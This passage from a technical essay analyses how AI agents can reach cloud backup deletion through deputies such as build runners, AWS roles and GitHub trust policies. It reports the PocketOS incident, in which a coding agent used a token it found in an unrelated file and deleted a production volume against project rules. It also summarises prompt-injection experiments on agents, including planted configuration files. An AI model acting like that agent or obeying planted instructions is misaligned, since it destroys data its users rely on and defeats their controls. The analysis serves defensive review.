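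A cloud role that can assume another role is similar to a subject with a take right, but cloud policies also contain explicit denials and conditions on the time, the network address or a resource's tags, which the take-grant model leaves out. A reviewer can ignore them and search the simpler graph, which can only overstate what is possible. If that graph includes every deputy and contains no path from the agent to the vault, the real rules don't allow one either. If it does contain a path, the reviewer has to check whether a denial or condition blocks it. The doctoral thesis *Practical Take-Grant Systems* used an extended version of the model to find weaknesses in an existing computer system and work out repairs.

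Bishop and Snyder's test for de facto acquisition also runs in linear time, but it covers only the flow of information. It could therefore show that an agent can learn what a backup contains, but not that the agent can get the backup deleted.

### The influence graph

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) applies graph search to companies that run several agents. Each agent is a point in an "influence graph". An arrow runs from agent U to agent V if U can either write to something V can read or communicate directly with V, and if the influence potential, Φ(U → V), is at least θ, a threshold the company sets.

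Influence potential measures how widely the two agents' access spans the company. Parisel arranges resources in a tree, with large divisions near the top and individual files, keys and queues at the bottom. The distance between two different resources is:

F × 2^−(2D+1)

D is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both resources, and F is a factor between 1 and 2 that increases with their sensitivity. When agents U and V interact through a shared resource, Φ is the greatest distance between anything U may write and anything V may read. In one of Parisel's examples, a finance agent can write wire transfers and an engineering agent can read release manifests. The lowest branch containing both resources is at depth 1 and F is 1.75, so Φ is 1.75 × 1/8, or 0.21875. That equals the example's threshold, and the agents also share a queue, so the graph includes an arrow between them.

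An agent's "effective autonomy" consists of its own actions and those of every agent it can reach by following the arrows. It is calculated by repeated addition, as reach is, with other agents as the deputies. Under Parisel's standard of least autonomy, a company limits how widely each agent's effective autonomy may spread and explicitly authorises every arrow. It also checks for harmful combinations, including what Parisel calls decision manipulation. In the example, one agent requests access to a release and writes the evidence that a second agent reads before deciding whether to grant it. The first agent can therefore influence the decision even though it can't approve anything itself.

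Parisel presents the graph as a way to choose which configurations to review. An arrow doesn't prove that data has passed between two agents, that one can command the other or that any sequence of actions has run. The model also leaves out time, workflow state and conditional approvals, so it may overestimate or underestimate the risk.

Parisel acknowledges two other limitations that are more serious for backups. The sensitivity labels cover confidentiality and integrity but not availability, and losing a backup is mainly a loss of availability. The distance formula also does not include the type of operation, so the distance between reading a backup and deleting it is zero.

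The threshold can also hide short paths. In Parisel's example, two agents meet through a queue in the finance division, but the resources are so close together that Φ is only about 0.014 and the graph omits the arrow. If Larkfield put its agent, runner and vault in one branch of the tree, the graph could omit the path to its backups in the same way. Setting θ to zero would avoid this, because every meeting would then produce an arrow.

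### The argument against identity-only analysis

An identity-only analysis lists the permissions attached to the agent's identity and stops there. The argument against relying on it has four premises:

1. The cloud provider decides on a request according to the identity that sends it.
2. Some deputies send requests under identities that may do things the agent may not.
3. The agent can set off such a deputy and thereby cause at least one of those things.
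4. The agent's permission list shows that it may set off the deputy, but not what the deputy may do.

The list can therefore omit effects the agent can cause, including the deletion of backups. Premise 1 describes how cloud access control normally works, although a company can add information about who prompted a request. Premise 2 is often true by design. A ticket script, for example, is useful because it can do things the person filing the ticket can't. Premise 3 may be false for some agents, so a company has to check it for each one. An agent that can only read logs may have no reach beyond its permissions. The argument shows that a company can't rule out backup deletion from a permission list alone, but not that every agent can cause it.

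Reach does not measure how likely a deletion is, so a company with hundreds of paths needs some way to rank them. A reachable deletion may be extremely unlikely on any one run, but agents can repeat an action so often that small risks add up. Suppose an agent starts a workflow 200 times a day, with a 1 in 100,000 chance each time of naming the wrong database. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one such error in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^73,000, or about 52%.

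SpecterOps' *The Clean Source Principle and the Future of Identity Security* (2025) answers the same objection by advising defenders to assume that an attacker will eventually control some ordinary user's account. SpecterOps, which sells software for finding attack paths, also calls the resulting attack a certainty. A reviewer doesn't need to treat it as certain. Likelihood helps a reviewer decide which paths to deal with first, but the reviewer has to find a path before estimating its likelihood.

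Making each deputy its owner's responsibility doesn't ensure that anyone examines the connections between systems. The owner is often the only person who can change what the deputy does, but may review the deployment role, correctly conclude that it needs permission to delete databases, and never ask who can start the workflow. Meanwhile, the person reviewing the agent sees only a harmless-looking permission to start the workflow. SpecterOps gives the example of a private GitHub repository whose users log in through Microsoft's Entra identity service, which copies accounts from a company's own Active Directory. The repository's security therefore depends on directory accounts that its administrator may never have heard of.

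Approval steps are a better objection, because some of them really do break the chain. If the runner can't proceed until a person has seen exactly which backups it will delete and has agreed, the agent can't cause the deletion alone. Counting the path anyway would repeat a mistake that Miller finds in older research, which ignored programs written specifically to restrict access. Whether an approval step works depends on its details:

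- The agent must not be able to give the approval itself, either directly or through another deputy.
- The approver needs reliable information about the effects, and not just the agent's own summary, or the agent may manipulate the decision.
- The approval must apply to the exact code and parameters that will run, so that nobody can change them afterwards.

An agent's power to approve can also extend its reach. An agent may have no access to sensitive data but still be able to approve someone else's access, which Parisel calls gatekeeping. A list of the resources an agent may use can easily miss this power.

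The last objection, that every employee who can start the workflow has the same indirect reach, is largely true. The fixed-point calculation is not specific to AI, and SpecterOps reports that in roughly 95% of the companies using its product, ordinary staff accounts have a path to the most powerful systems. Employees' permission lists are misleading for the same reason, so a company should review those as well.

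An agent can still create a new path, because it may act on text from people who have no account at the company. If a customer can send a support message that Larkfield's agent will read, the calculation can start with the customer, whose only ability in round 0 is to send a message. If the agent might follow instructions in that message, round 1 adds the agent's permissions, and round 2 adds what the runner, the tool server and the ticket scripts can do. An outsider could also try to deceive an employee, so the difference is partly one of degree. But the employee's access existed before the agent did, and the company created the route from a support message through the agent to the vault by connecting the agent to both.

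## What counts as deleting a backup

A reviewer looking for paths from an agent to backup deletion first has to decide which effects count. Besides deletion of a stored copy, a company can lose its backups when someone changes a retention setting, retires a database, destroys an encryption key or closes an account. Each of these actions needs a different permission. Some losses are immediate, while others can be reversed for days or months.

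### When a backup is gone

To restore from a copy, a company needs the copy itself, a working key to decrypt it and access to the account that holds it. For a copy c at time t:

restorable(c, t) = stored(c, t) ∧ decryptable(c, t) ∧ accessible(c, t)

Anything that makes one of these conditions permanently false destroys the backup, even if the copy is still in its vault.

Some actions interrupt access to a backup without deleting it. On AWS, disabling a machine image (the template for starting a server) can block restores of server backups, even in a locked vault, until someone enables the image again. A reviewer should list such interruptions separately from deletions because the data survives, though the difference may not matter to a company that needs to restore today.

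Other actions begin as interruptions and become permanent later. The company loses the backup if nobody notices and reverses the action while that is still possible. The provider or the company's settings usually determine how long the action can be reversed. The time it takes someone to notice and reverse it is harder to estimate, and it can be long, because many companies look at their backups only when they need one.

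### Six ways to lose a backup

The table below covers AWS. Other providers divide up the permissions differently. The databases in it are those in RDS, Amazon's managed database service, which makes automated backups and lets users take snapshots manually. Vaults belong to a separate service, AWS Backup.

| How the company loses the backup | Permission involved | When the loss takes effect | What can still undo it |
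|---|---|---|---|
| Someone deletes the copy | Delete a recovery point (`DeleteRecoveryPoint`) or an automated backup (`DeleteDBInstanceAutomatedBackup`) | Immediately | Usually only another copy |
| Someone shortens its retention | Modify the database (`ModifyDBInstance`) or change a recovery point's lifecycle (`UpdateRecoveryPointLifecycle`) | Immediately if a database's retention becomes zero; for a vault copy, when the new period ends | Another copy; for a vault copy, a longer period set before it expires |
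| Someone deletes the database and its backups go with it | Delete the database (`DeleteDBInstance`) | Immediately for automated backups, unless the caller keeps them | Manual or final snapshots, or copies in another region; AWS Support may recover the database for up to six days |
| Someone destroys the encryption key | Schedule the key's deletion | The key stops working at once and is gone after 7 to 30 days | Cancelling before the wait ends |
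| Someone stops the schedule | Delete the backup plan (`DeleteBackupPlan`) or remove the database from it (`DeleteBackupSelection`) | Gradually, as old copies expire | Restarting the schedule, though not for the days missed |
| Someone closes the account | Close the account (`CloseAccount`) | Access ends at once; deletion follows after 90 days | AWS Support can reopen the account within the 90 days |

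Even direct deletion is easier for a program than for a person. AWS's *Deleting retained automated backups* describes a web console in which users must type "delete me" to delete a backup. The equivalent command requires only the database's identifier. Agents, runners and scripts generally use commands, so they don't encounter this confirmation step.

Shortening the retention period is the easiest way to delete backups by accident. Setting a database's retention period to zero turns off automated backups and deletes all the existing ones. AWS strongly discourages this, but mentions that someone might want to turn backups off temporarily while loading a lot of data. An agent asked to speed up a large import could therefore turn them off. If it turned them on again an hour later, the company could restore the database only to points after backups resumed.

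AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* explains that whoever deletes an RDS database chooses whether to take a final snapshot and whether to keep the automated backups. If they decline both, RDS deletes the automated backups in the same region (the same group of data centres), and nobody can recover them. Manual snapshots survive, as do automated backups that the company has replicated to another region. A Terraform run deleted automated backups along with the database of DataTalks.Club, an online course community. Choosing to keep automated backups only delays their loss, because they still expire after the database is deleted and no new ones replace them, according to AWS's *Retaining automated backups*.

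Destroying an encryption key leaves every copy in place but makes it unreadable. AWS requires a wait of 7 to 30 days before it deletes a key. Whoever schedules the deletion chooses the length, and the default is 30 days. An agent that sets the request's parameters could cut the company's time to react from 30 days to 7. AWS keeps no record of what a key has encrypted, so nobody can look up which backups depend on it. It does let companies set an alarm for attempts to use a key that is awaiting deletion. At Larkfield, the nightly copy to the vault needs the key, so the alarm would probably sound within a day. A key that protects only old archives might not be used before the wait ends.

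Stopping the backup schedule deletes nothing that day, but old copies keep expiring and no new ones replace them. If Larkfield keeps thirty daily copies and someone deletes the backup plan, it loses one copy a day. After ten days it has twenty copies, the newest of them ten days old, and after thirty days it has none. A schedule that keeps running can have a similar result if an agent damages the live data and nobody notices. Each night the backup service adds a copy of the damaged data and removes an old good one, so within a month only damaged copies remain.

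According to AWS, closing an account makes everything in it unavailable, and AWS deletes the contents after 90 days unless someone has Support reopen the account. People are likely to notice if the production account closes, but a backup account that nobody has opened for a year could stay closed for much longer before anyone tries to restore from it.

### Why a search for "delete backup" misses most of these

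AWS calls a stored backup a recovery point, so the permission to delete one is `DeleteRecoveryPoint`. If Larkfield's reviewer searches every role for "DeleteBackup", they will find the permissions to delete backup plans and vaults instead. Searching for `DeleteRecoveryPoint` would find it in the vault-administrator role, but that search covers only part of the table's first row.

The permissions in the other rows have ordinary uses. Staff need `ModifyDBInstance` to make a database larger, so a ticket script that resizes databases probably has it. The same permission lets the script set backup retention to zero. The permission to schedule a key's deletion belongs to the key service and doesn't have "backup" in its name. A tool that maps permissions finds this route only if it connects each key to the backups that key protects.

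Sorting permissions by access level doesn't help much either. In its list of permissions for AWS Backup, AWS gives each one a level such as "Read" or "Write". "Write" includes creating a backup plan, deleting a plan, deleting a recovery point and removing a vault's lock. A reviewer who flagged every "Write" permission in that list would flag many harmless ones and still miss the permissions for databases and keys, which belong to other services.

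AWS's *backup-recovery-point-manual-deletion-disabled* describes an automated check of whether a vault's access policy prevents people from deleting backups by hand. To pass, the policy must deny three permissions: deleting a recovery point, changing its lifecycle and replacing the vault's access policy. Someone who can change the lifecycle could shorten the retention period so that AWS Backup deletes the recovery point, and someone who can replace the policy could write a new one without the denial. The description doesn't mention a fourth permission, which allows the holder to delete the access policy altogether. A vault can therefore pass the check even if an identity with that permission could remove the denial and then use whatever delete permission it already had.

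The wider search changes the result for Larkfield. The deployment role manages production resources, including the databases, their snapshots and the key that encrypts the vault copies. If the platform team stopped the role from assuming the vault-administrator role, nobody could use the deployment workflow to delete a copy in the vault. But a run could still delete the production snapshots and schedule the key's deletion. Unless someone cancelled the key's deletion in time, Larkfield could no longer decrypt the copies in the vault.

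### What the protections stop

Deletion protection is an RDS setting that blocks requests to delete a database. AWS turns it on by default for databases created in the console, so a reviewer should check those that infrastructure tools create. The setting stops a single mistaken delete request, but anyone who can modify the database can turn it off without an outage and then delete the database. It also doesn't protect the database's backups, and the permission to turn it off also allows someone to reduce backup retention to zero.

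With soft delete, a service marks data as deleted but doesn't erase it until a waiting period ends, so the deletion can be reversed until then. This protects well against an agent's mistake if somebody notices in time. With a 48-hour wait, a deletion at 4 p.m. on Friday becomes permanent at 4 p.m. on Sunday, before most office staff are back at work. Soft delete also covers only the operations the provider has applied it to. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on the support forum of the hosting company Railway, a customer who had deleted data inside a database asked for the kind of recovery Railway had given another company that had lost a whole disk. The reply was that the cases were very different, because Railway's safeguards apply when someone deletes the disk.

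A retention lock is stronger, but its strength depends on the mode. In both modes that AWS offers for its vaults, AWS Backup rejects any request to delete a copy early or change its lifecycle, even from the account's root user. In governance mode, however, a user with the right permission can remove the lock and then delete the copies. Deletion then takes two steps instead of one, which helps only if no deputy within the agent's reach can take both. Locks on individual disk snapshots work similarly. AWS's *Amazon EBS snapshot lock concepts* explains that users with suitable permissions can unlock a snapshot in governance mode at any time.

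In compliance mode, nobody, including AWS, can remove the lock while the vault contains backups. The mode takes full effect only after a grace period of at least three days, which the customer chooses. During the grace period, AWS already refuses deletions, but an identity with permission can still remove the lock. If the command or infrastructure file that creates the lock leaves out the number of days in the grace period, AWS creates a governance lock instead. A reviewer who sees only that a vault is locked can't tell whether an administrator could unlock it.

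Even a compliance lock leaves several rows of the table open:

- It doesn't stop anyone from destroying the encryption key.
- If the company closes the account and doesn't reopen it within 90 days, AWS deletes the vault's contents despite the lock.
- It keeps each copy only until that copy's own retention period ends. AWS's *How do I migrate an Amazon RDS continuous backup recovery point* confirms that copies in a locked vault continue to expire after someone points the backup plan at another vault.
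- It protects future copies only as well as its settings allow. Without a minimum retention period, someone can edit the plan so that new copies last a very short time. With a minimum, AWS rejects backup jobs that ask for less, so the same edit stops new backups altogether.

Compliance locks also have a cost. If someone sets a copy's retention to "Always" by mistake and the grace period ends, the company has to pay to store that copy forever.

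Putting the vault in a separate account stops production identities from deleting copies directly. AWS's *Vault access policies* states that AWS Backup rejects every request from another account except one to copy a backup into the vault, whatever the vault's policy allows. AWS Backup would therefore refuse a request from Larkfield's deployment role to delete a vault copy. But the vault-administrator role is in the backup account, so once the runner has assumed that role, the request no longer comes from another account.

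Another gap in vault policies is that they control only requests to AWS Backup, and some database and disk snapshots are also accessible through the services that created them. AWS doesn't let its server service delete disk snapshots that AWS Backup manages, but users can still share those snapshots or move them to a different storage tier unless another policy prevents it.

AWS also sells what it calls a logically air-gapped vault. According to AWS, each one has a compliance-mode lock and, by default, an encryption key that AWS owns. Customers can't delete AWS-owned keys, so backups can be made unreadable by deleting the key only if the company uses its own. According to AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault*, a company can also share the vault with other accounts, which can then restore from it. If Larkfield moved its copies to such a vault and kept the default key, the deployment workflow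 couldn't delete them early or make them unreadable, but it could still stop new copies from arriving.

Some companies want several people to approve any deletion of a backup, which would stop an agent from causing the deletion alone if the approval step is sound. For these vaults, AWS's multi-party approval is mainly for recovery. As AWS describes it, a group of trusted people can approve access to an air-gapped vault from a separate recovery account, so a company can restore its data when the account that owns the vault may have been compromised or can't be accessed. Early deletion needs no approvers there, because the compliance lock already forbids it. Approval for deletions makes more sense where a company must sometimes erase data early, for example for privacy reasons, and can't accept a lock that nobody can lift. In either case, a reviewer should check who can choose the approvers,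 since AWS treats attaching an approval team to a vault as one more "Write" permission.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its production database on a Railway volume, which is a virtual disk. Its founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in a post on X that circulated under the title *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

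On Friday, April 24, 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. Its credentials didn't match those the environment required, and it tried to fix this by deleting a volume. It found the Railway API token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single `volumeDelete` request with the identifier of the production volume, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds.

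(Some reports imply that the deletion happened on Saturday, the day Crane posted. Crane's text places it on the day after April 23, and AI Incident Database's *Railway API* also gives April 24.)

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. This is plausible, but it is an explanation the model wrote afterwards, not a record of what led to the deletion. The sequence of actions is better evidence. Crane's project rules prohibited destructive commands without an explicit request, and the agent ran one anyway.

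The backups disappeared along with the database because Railway stored a volume's backups on the volume itself. Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The most recent backup Crane could still use was three months old. PocketOS restored it, but when rental customers arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Farrant (2026), in *AI coding assistant wipes company's entire database and then writes an apology*, puts the outage at more than 30 hours.

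Railway recovered the data on Sunday, April 26. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the recovery took about 30 minutes once they were in touch. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) reports that Railway found a more recent backup than the one PocketOS had restored. The widespread story that an agent destroyed all of a company's backups is therefore wrong about the final outcome, although for two days Crane had no reason to expect a better outcome.

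In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab's description of the customer's backups differs slightly from Crane's: the request deleted the records of the backups together with the volume, which made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy Railway used for the recovery, but the customer could neither see nor restore it without Railway's help.

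Customers couldn't count on that help. In *Postgress volume lost*, another thread on Railway's forum, a customer asked about a volume deleted on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that a `volumeDelete` request deleted a volume immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. This soft delete therefore didn't cover deletions by programs, including the agent.

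Crane complains that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab of Railway says that the company already offered tokens limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, but that its token page didn't make the choice clear and that PocketOS's token had access to the whole account. Both descriptions fit the event. A token limited to staging couldn't have deleted the production volume. But Crane needed a token that could only change domains, and the limits Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, not which operations it allows. Crane later accepted part of the blame, telling critics that PocketOS's mistake was keeping a production key on a computer.

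Railway has since changed its interface so that volume deletions made by a program can also be reversed for 48 hours, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026). Abdelwahab writes that Railway now delays deleting the backups as well. But wiping a volume still deletes all its backups, which Railway's *Backups* lists as a limitation of the feature. A customer now has 48 hours to notice and undo a deletion, but needs a copy stored elsewhere to be safe after that.

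This wasn't a confused-deputy failure, because the agent found a credential and used it directly. The token gave access to everything in the account, so Railway did only what the token's holder was permitted to do, though someone could argue that its software acted as a deputy by removing the backups when the agent had asked it to delete only the volume. PocketOS lost access to its backups because one request could remove both the data and its copies, and because the agent could read a file containing a token that allowed this request.

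## Build and deployment runners

The PocketOS agent had to find a token before it could delete a volume, but an agent that can start a build runner doesn't need to find one, because the runner obtains its own credentials on every run. On GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running workflows, the cloud provider checks facts about the run to decide whether to issue those credentials. Most of these facts describe the workflow, and few describe the agent that started it.

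### From trigger to cloud credentials

Larkfield's deployment workflow uses GitHub's signed identity tokens instead of a stored AWS key. GitHub documents how to set up this exchange with AWS. At Larkfield, one run goes like this:

1. The agent asks GitHub to start the workflow. GitHub calls this kind of manual start a `workflow_dispatch` event.
2. GitHub reads the workflow file and starts a runner, which copies the repository's code onto its disk.
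3. The job requests an identity token from GitHub.
4. The runner sends the token to AWS and names the role it wants.
5. AWS verifies GitHub's signature and compares the token's claims, which are statements about the run, with the conditions in the role's trust policy.
6. If they match, AWS returns temporary credentials for the deployment role.
7. The runner uses these credentials to change production, and to assume the vault-administrator role if the job calls for it.

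The agent takes part only in the first step. It never handles the token or the credentials, unless the job prints them in a log that the agent can read.

In the third step, GitHub issues a token only if the workflow file gives the job the `id-token: write` permission. Despite its name, this permission only lets the job request a token, not change anything. But anyone who can edit the workflow file can add the permission, so the trust policy has to keep the wrong jobs out.

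A workflow that relies on a stored cloud key skips the exchange, so AWS receives only the key, not the identity of the branch or workflow using it. In a March roadmap, GitHub (2026) acknowledged that its stored secrets applied to whole repositories or organisations, which made them hard to use safely. It planned to let companies tie a secret to a branch, environment or workflow, so that a modified workflow would not receive it.

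### What the cloud provider checks

GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* lists the claims in a token. `repository` identifies the repository, `ref` the branch or tag, and `actor` the account that started the run. `environment` names the deployment target, such as production, if the job specifies one. The subject, `sub`, combines several of these facts in one string, and trust policies typically rely on it.

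If a job specifies an environment, the subject includes the environment but not the branch. If it doesn't, and a pull request (a proposed code change) started the run, the subject contains `pull_request`. Otherwise it contains the branch or tag. The table shows four conditions that Larkfield could put in the deployment role's trust policy. An asterisk matches anything.

| Condition on the subject | Jobs that can take the role |
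|---|---|
| `repo:larkfield/infra:ref:refs/heads/main` | Jobs on the main branch of the infrastructure repository that specify no environment |
| `repo:larkfield/infra:environment:production` | Jobs in that repository that specify the production environment, on any branch the environment accepts |
| `repo:larkfield/infra:*` | Every job in that repository, including those on unreviewed branches |
| `repo:larkfield/*` | Every job in every repository Larkfield owns |

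(In repositories created after July 15, 2026, the subject also contains numeric IDs for the owner and the repository. They prevent someone who registers an abandoned name from reproducing its old subject. The table assumes that Larkfield's repositories are older.)

With the last condition, an agent that maintains the marketing website could write a workflow in the website's repository that requests the deployment role, and AWS would grant it. The agent wouldn't need access to the infrastructure repository, so a reviewer who checked only who has access to that repository would miss this path.

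Such a condition is easy to create by accident. AWS's *Create a role for OpenID Connect federation (console)* describes a form that requires the organisation's name but not the repository or branch. If someone leaves those two fields empty, AWS fills them with wildcards.

AWS rejects a GitHub trust policy if its condition on the subject is missing or consists only of wildcards, because workflows in strangers' repositories could then assume the role. But according to AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers*, AWS makes this check only when someone creates or changes a trust policy. A role created before AWS introduced the check may still be open to all of GitHub, so a reviewer has to read the old policies too.

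Some conditions are broad because AWS offered no good alternative when they were written. By default the subject can't contain both a branch and an environment, so a policy that used only the subject couldn't require both. The cloud consultancy Classmethod reports that it often resorted to wildcards for this reason. On February 2, 2026, AWS (2026) began to support conditions on several individual GitHub claims, so a policy can now require a repository, a branch and an environment together. GitHub's setup guide still has a note that AWS doesn't support custom claims, so a team that follows the guide may never look for these conditions.

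AWS can check most of these claims only when the runner assumes the role. In its list of condition keys, AWS marks `repository`, `ref`, `environment` and `actor` as unavailable in the session that follows. A rule about deleting databases therefore can't refer to the account that started the run. But the subject stays available, so Larkfield could deny deletions to any session of the deployment role whose subject doesn't contain the production environment.

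### Three degrees of control over a run

By default, every user with write access to a repository can start its workflows, according to GitHub (2026). Write access also lets a user push changes to the code. If Larkfield's platform team gave its agent's GitHub account write access, as the simplest way to let it start the deployment workflow, the agent can also change what the workflow runs. The entry "start the deployment workflow" in its permission list would then understate its access. A token restricted to starting workflows would avoid this.

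In June 2026, GitHub introduced a preview of rules that limit who can start workflows and which events can start them. For example, an administrator can let only a repository's maintainers start workflows manually. A trial mode reports which runs the rules would have blocked, and Larkfield could use it to see which workflows its agents start. GitHub separately holds some suspicious runs until a repository owner approves them. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* advises owners to escalate unclear cases instead of approving them to clear the queue. GitHub probably wouldn't flag an ordinary deployment with the wrong database name as suspicious.

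An agent that can also set a workflow's inputs has more control, and the trust policy can't restrict those inputs because none of the claims in GitHub's list records them. If Larkfield's agent runs the workflow once to retire a test database and once to retire the production database, both tokens AWS receives match the trust policy. Any check on the database name has to be in the workflow or in the permissions of the role it uses. Inputs also include any outside text the workflow reads, such as the title of a pull request.

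The third degree of control is the ability to change the workflow or the code it runs. GitHub runs the version of the workflow file in the commit (the saved set of changes) that triggered the run. An agent with write access could therefore push a new branch whose deployment workflow no longer checks the database name, and start the workflow there. The two types of rule GitHub has introduced so far restrict which accounts and events can start a workflow, but they don't cover the contents of the file. An agent that is allowed to start workflows could therefore still run a version it had changed, although GitHub presents the rules as closing this gap.

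A trust policy that accepts only the main branch would stop that run, because the token would contain the name of the new branch. The agent would then have to get its change into the main branch, where a company can require a person to review it. The reviewer has to check the workflow file and the build scripts, tests and infrastructure files it uses.

Companies can keep a shared workflow in a separate repository that the agent can't edit. The `job_workflow_ref` claim identifies that workflow, so AWS can require it. This locks the steps of the job, but not the files those steps read, and not necessarily the outside code they use. Workflows commonly use components published by others, and often refer to them by tags that the publishers can move to new code. GitHub's March roadmap describes how one compromised component can immediately affect every workflow that refers to it this way, and proposes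 a lock file that would record exact versions.

### Why a sandbox around the agent doesn't contain the runner

A sandbox limits the files, programs and network addresses available to the agent's own process. However, the agent needs only a connection to GitHub to start a workflow, which then runs on a different machine with a different network and different credentials. If Larkfield blocked every address except those of GitHub and the model's provider, its agent could not contact AWS directly, but the runner would still contact AWS on the agent's behalf.

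The runner may have fewer restrictions than the agent. As of March 2026, GitHub-hosted runners could connect to any address on the internet, and GitHub was planning a firewall for them. Goel points out that workflow logs may contain tokens, which an agent able to read the logs could pick up. An agent that writes scripts and chains several workflows might also get around an approval step that normally comes before deployment. A sandbox is still worth having because it can keep an agent away from credentials left on a developer's computer, but it doesn't limit what a runner does.

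Goel argues this point without measuring it, but reports a small experiment on related risks. The agent used GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, and had five tools, which let it read files, write files, run shell commands, send web requests and run pipelines. Goel ran each of four scenarios ten times without protection and ten times with a simple safeguard, for a total of 80 runs. Goel counted a run as unsafe if the agent went beyond its task, for example by using a privileged tool it didn't need or by exposing a secret.

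| Scenario | Safeguard | Unsafe runs before | Unsafe runs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses a shell although file tools would do | Limit the tools it may use | 40% | 0% |
| A repository file contains planted instructions | Filter the content | 90% | 50% |
| Secrets are present in the agent's environment | Remove them | 100% | 0% |
| A pipeline script sends secrets out | Check the script against a policy | 100% | 0% |

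The fourth scenario is the closest to a build runner. The agent ran the harmful pipeline in every run, and a check outside the model always stopped it. The check also shortened the work by 208 seconds, because the agent made fewer exploratory calls. Filtering out planted instructions worked much less well. Half the runs still leaked a secret, and retries added 3,219 seconds. The first scenario is a weaker example of danger, because no secrets leaked and an agent may use a shell harmlessly.

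These rates come from one model and four artificial tasks, and Goel doesn't offer them as estimates for real companies. Zero unsafe runs out of ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 28%, at the 95% confidence level. The experiment measured unsafe actions and leaked secrets, and no scenario involved deleting anything. The results support placing a check between the agent and the pipeline, but a company can't use them to estimate how often its own agent would start a destructive job.

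### Testing agents in real pipelines

Many companies also put an agent inside the runner, usually to review code. The agent then has the job's credentials and can end up using them on behalf of whoever wrote the text it reads. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) counted roughly 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that refer to Anthropic's review agent, and a few thousand more that refer to Google's and OpenAI's. They ran real workflows in temporary repositories and tried eleven attacks on agents from four providers, five times each. In each attack, an outsider with no access to the repository submitted text or files.

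Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack. The most effective attacks used configuration files. Coding agents read the project owner's standing instructions from files such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`. When an outsider's pull request includes such a file, the runner copies it with the rest of the proposed code, and the agent may follow it before anyone has accepted the change. Seven of nine models followed malicious instructions delivered this way, while six of the nine refused every attempt to steal data or sway the review through the text of a pull request or issue. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 also resisted the configuration files, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Google model tested, did not.

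The attackers aimed to steal credentials, get flawed code approved, list private repositories or run up the owner's bill. None of them tried to delete data, but the attacks still matter for backups because a stolen credential or an approved code change can give an outsider control over a later deployment.

Isbarov and colleagues also compared their live results with three established tests that simulate an agent's tools. They used 69 combinations of attack, model and task, of which 14 succeeded in real pipelines. The best test, AgentDojo, predicted four of those 14 successes and wrongly predicted success in eight of the 55 cases that failed. The other two predicted none of the 14. One reason is that GitHub's standard step for copying code leaves a GitHub token on the runner's disk, and the simulated disks contained no such token. A reviewer therefore can't judge an agent in a pipeline by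 testing the model alone, though the results don't show that simulation fails in general, because these tests weren't designed to imitate build systems.

Isbarov and colleagues tested a workflow in which an agent reads the log of a failed build and repairs the code. Text planted in a test's error message led the agent to move a release label onto unreviewed code in all five runs from the repository owner's account. From an outsider's account, the workflow never started because GitHub leaves out information that it requires. The researchers dropped the attack because it needs permission to push code, which they assumed an outside attacker would not have. A company's own coding agent often has that permission, so this attack may matter more to companies than some of the published ones.

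GitHub can require a maintainer to approve an outside contributor's run before any job starts. Isbarov and colleagues reason that withholding approval would prevent every attack they studied, since the agent would never run, but they didn't test this. The drawback is that contributors get no automatic review until a person has looked at their work. Once the maintainer approves, the agent is as exposed as before, because approval doesn't remove the malicious text or limit what the agent can do.

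They did measure several automatic defences, using nine attacks that arrive through pull requests and five ordinary review tasks:

| Defence | Attacks that still worked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Keep the GitHub token off the runner's disk | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Both of these, and remove text files in the `.md` format | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
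| Run only for trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |

Restricting the service to trusted authors stops all nine attacks because they all came from outsiders. It would offer little protection if a company's own agent, on the trusted list, followed planted instructions and submitted the harmful change itself. The counts are also uncertain, since an attack that failed in all five runs could still have a success rate of up to 43%.

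### An intrusion from GitHub into AWS

In 2025, human attackers used the link between GitHub and AWS to destroy production data. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, investigated the case, and Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes it without naming the victim.

The attack began on August 24, 2025, when an unknown group slipped malware into Nx, a popular set of development tools. An employee of the victim later opened a code editor with an Nx plug-in, and the plug-in installed the infected update. The malware stole the employee's GitHub token and posted it in a public repository. It also prompted a language-model tool already installed on the employee's computer to search for configuration files, which is the only use of AI that Google describes in the attack.

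Two days later, a group that Google calls UNC6426 began exploring the company's GitHub repositories. It obtained the credentials of a GitHub service account with a tool that extracts secrets from build systems by running malicious pipelines in them. On the third day it used that account to get temporary AWS credentials for a role called `Github-Actions-CloudFormation`, which let the company's own workflows deploy to AWS. The role could also create other roles, and the attackers used it to create one with full administrator rights less than 72 hours after the first theft.

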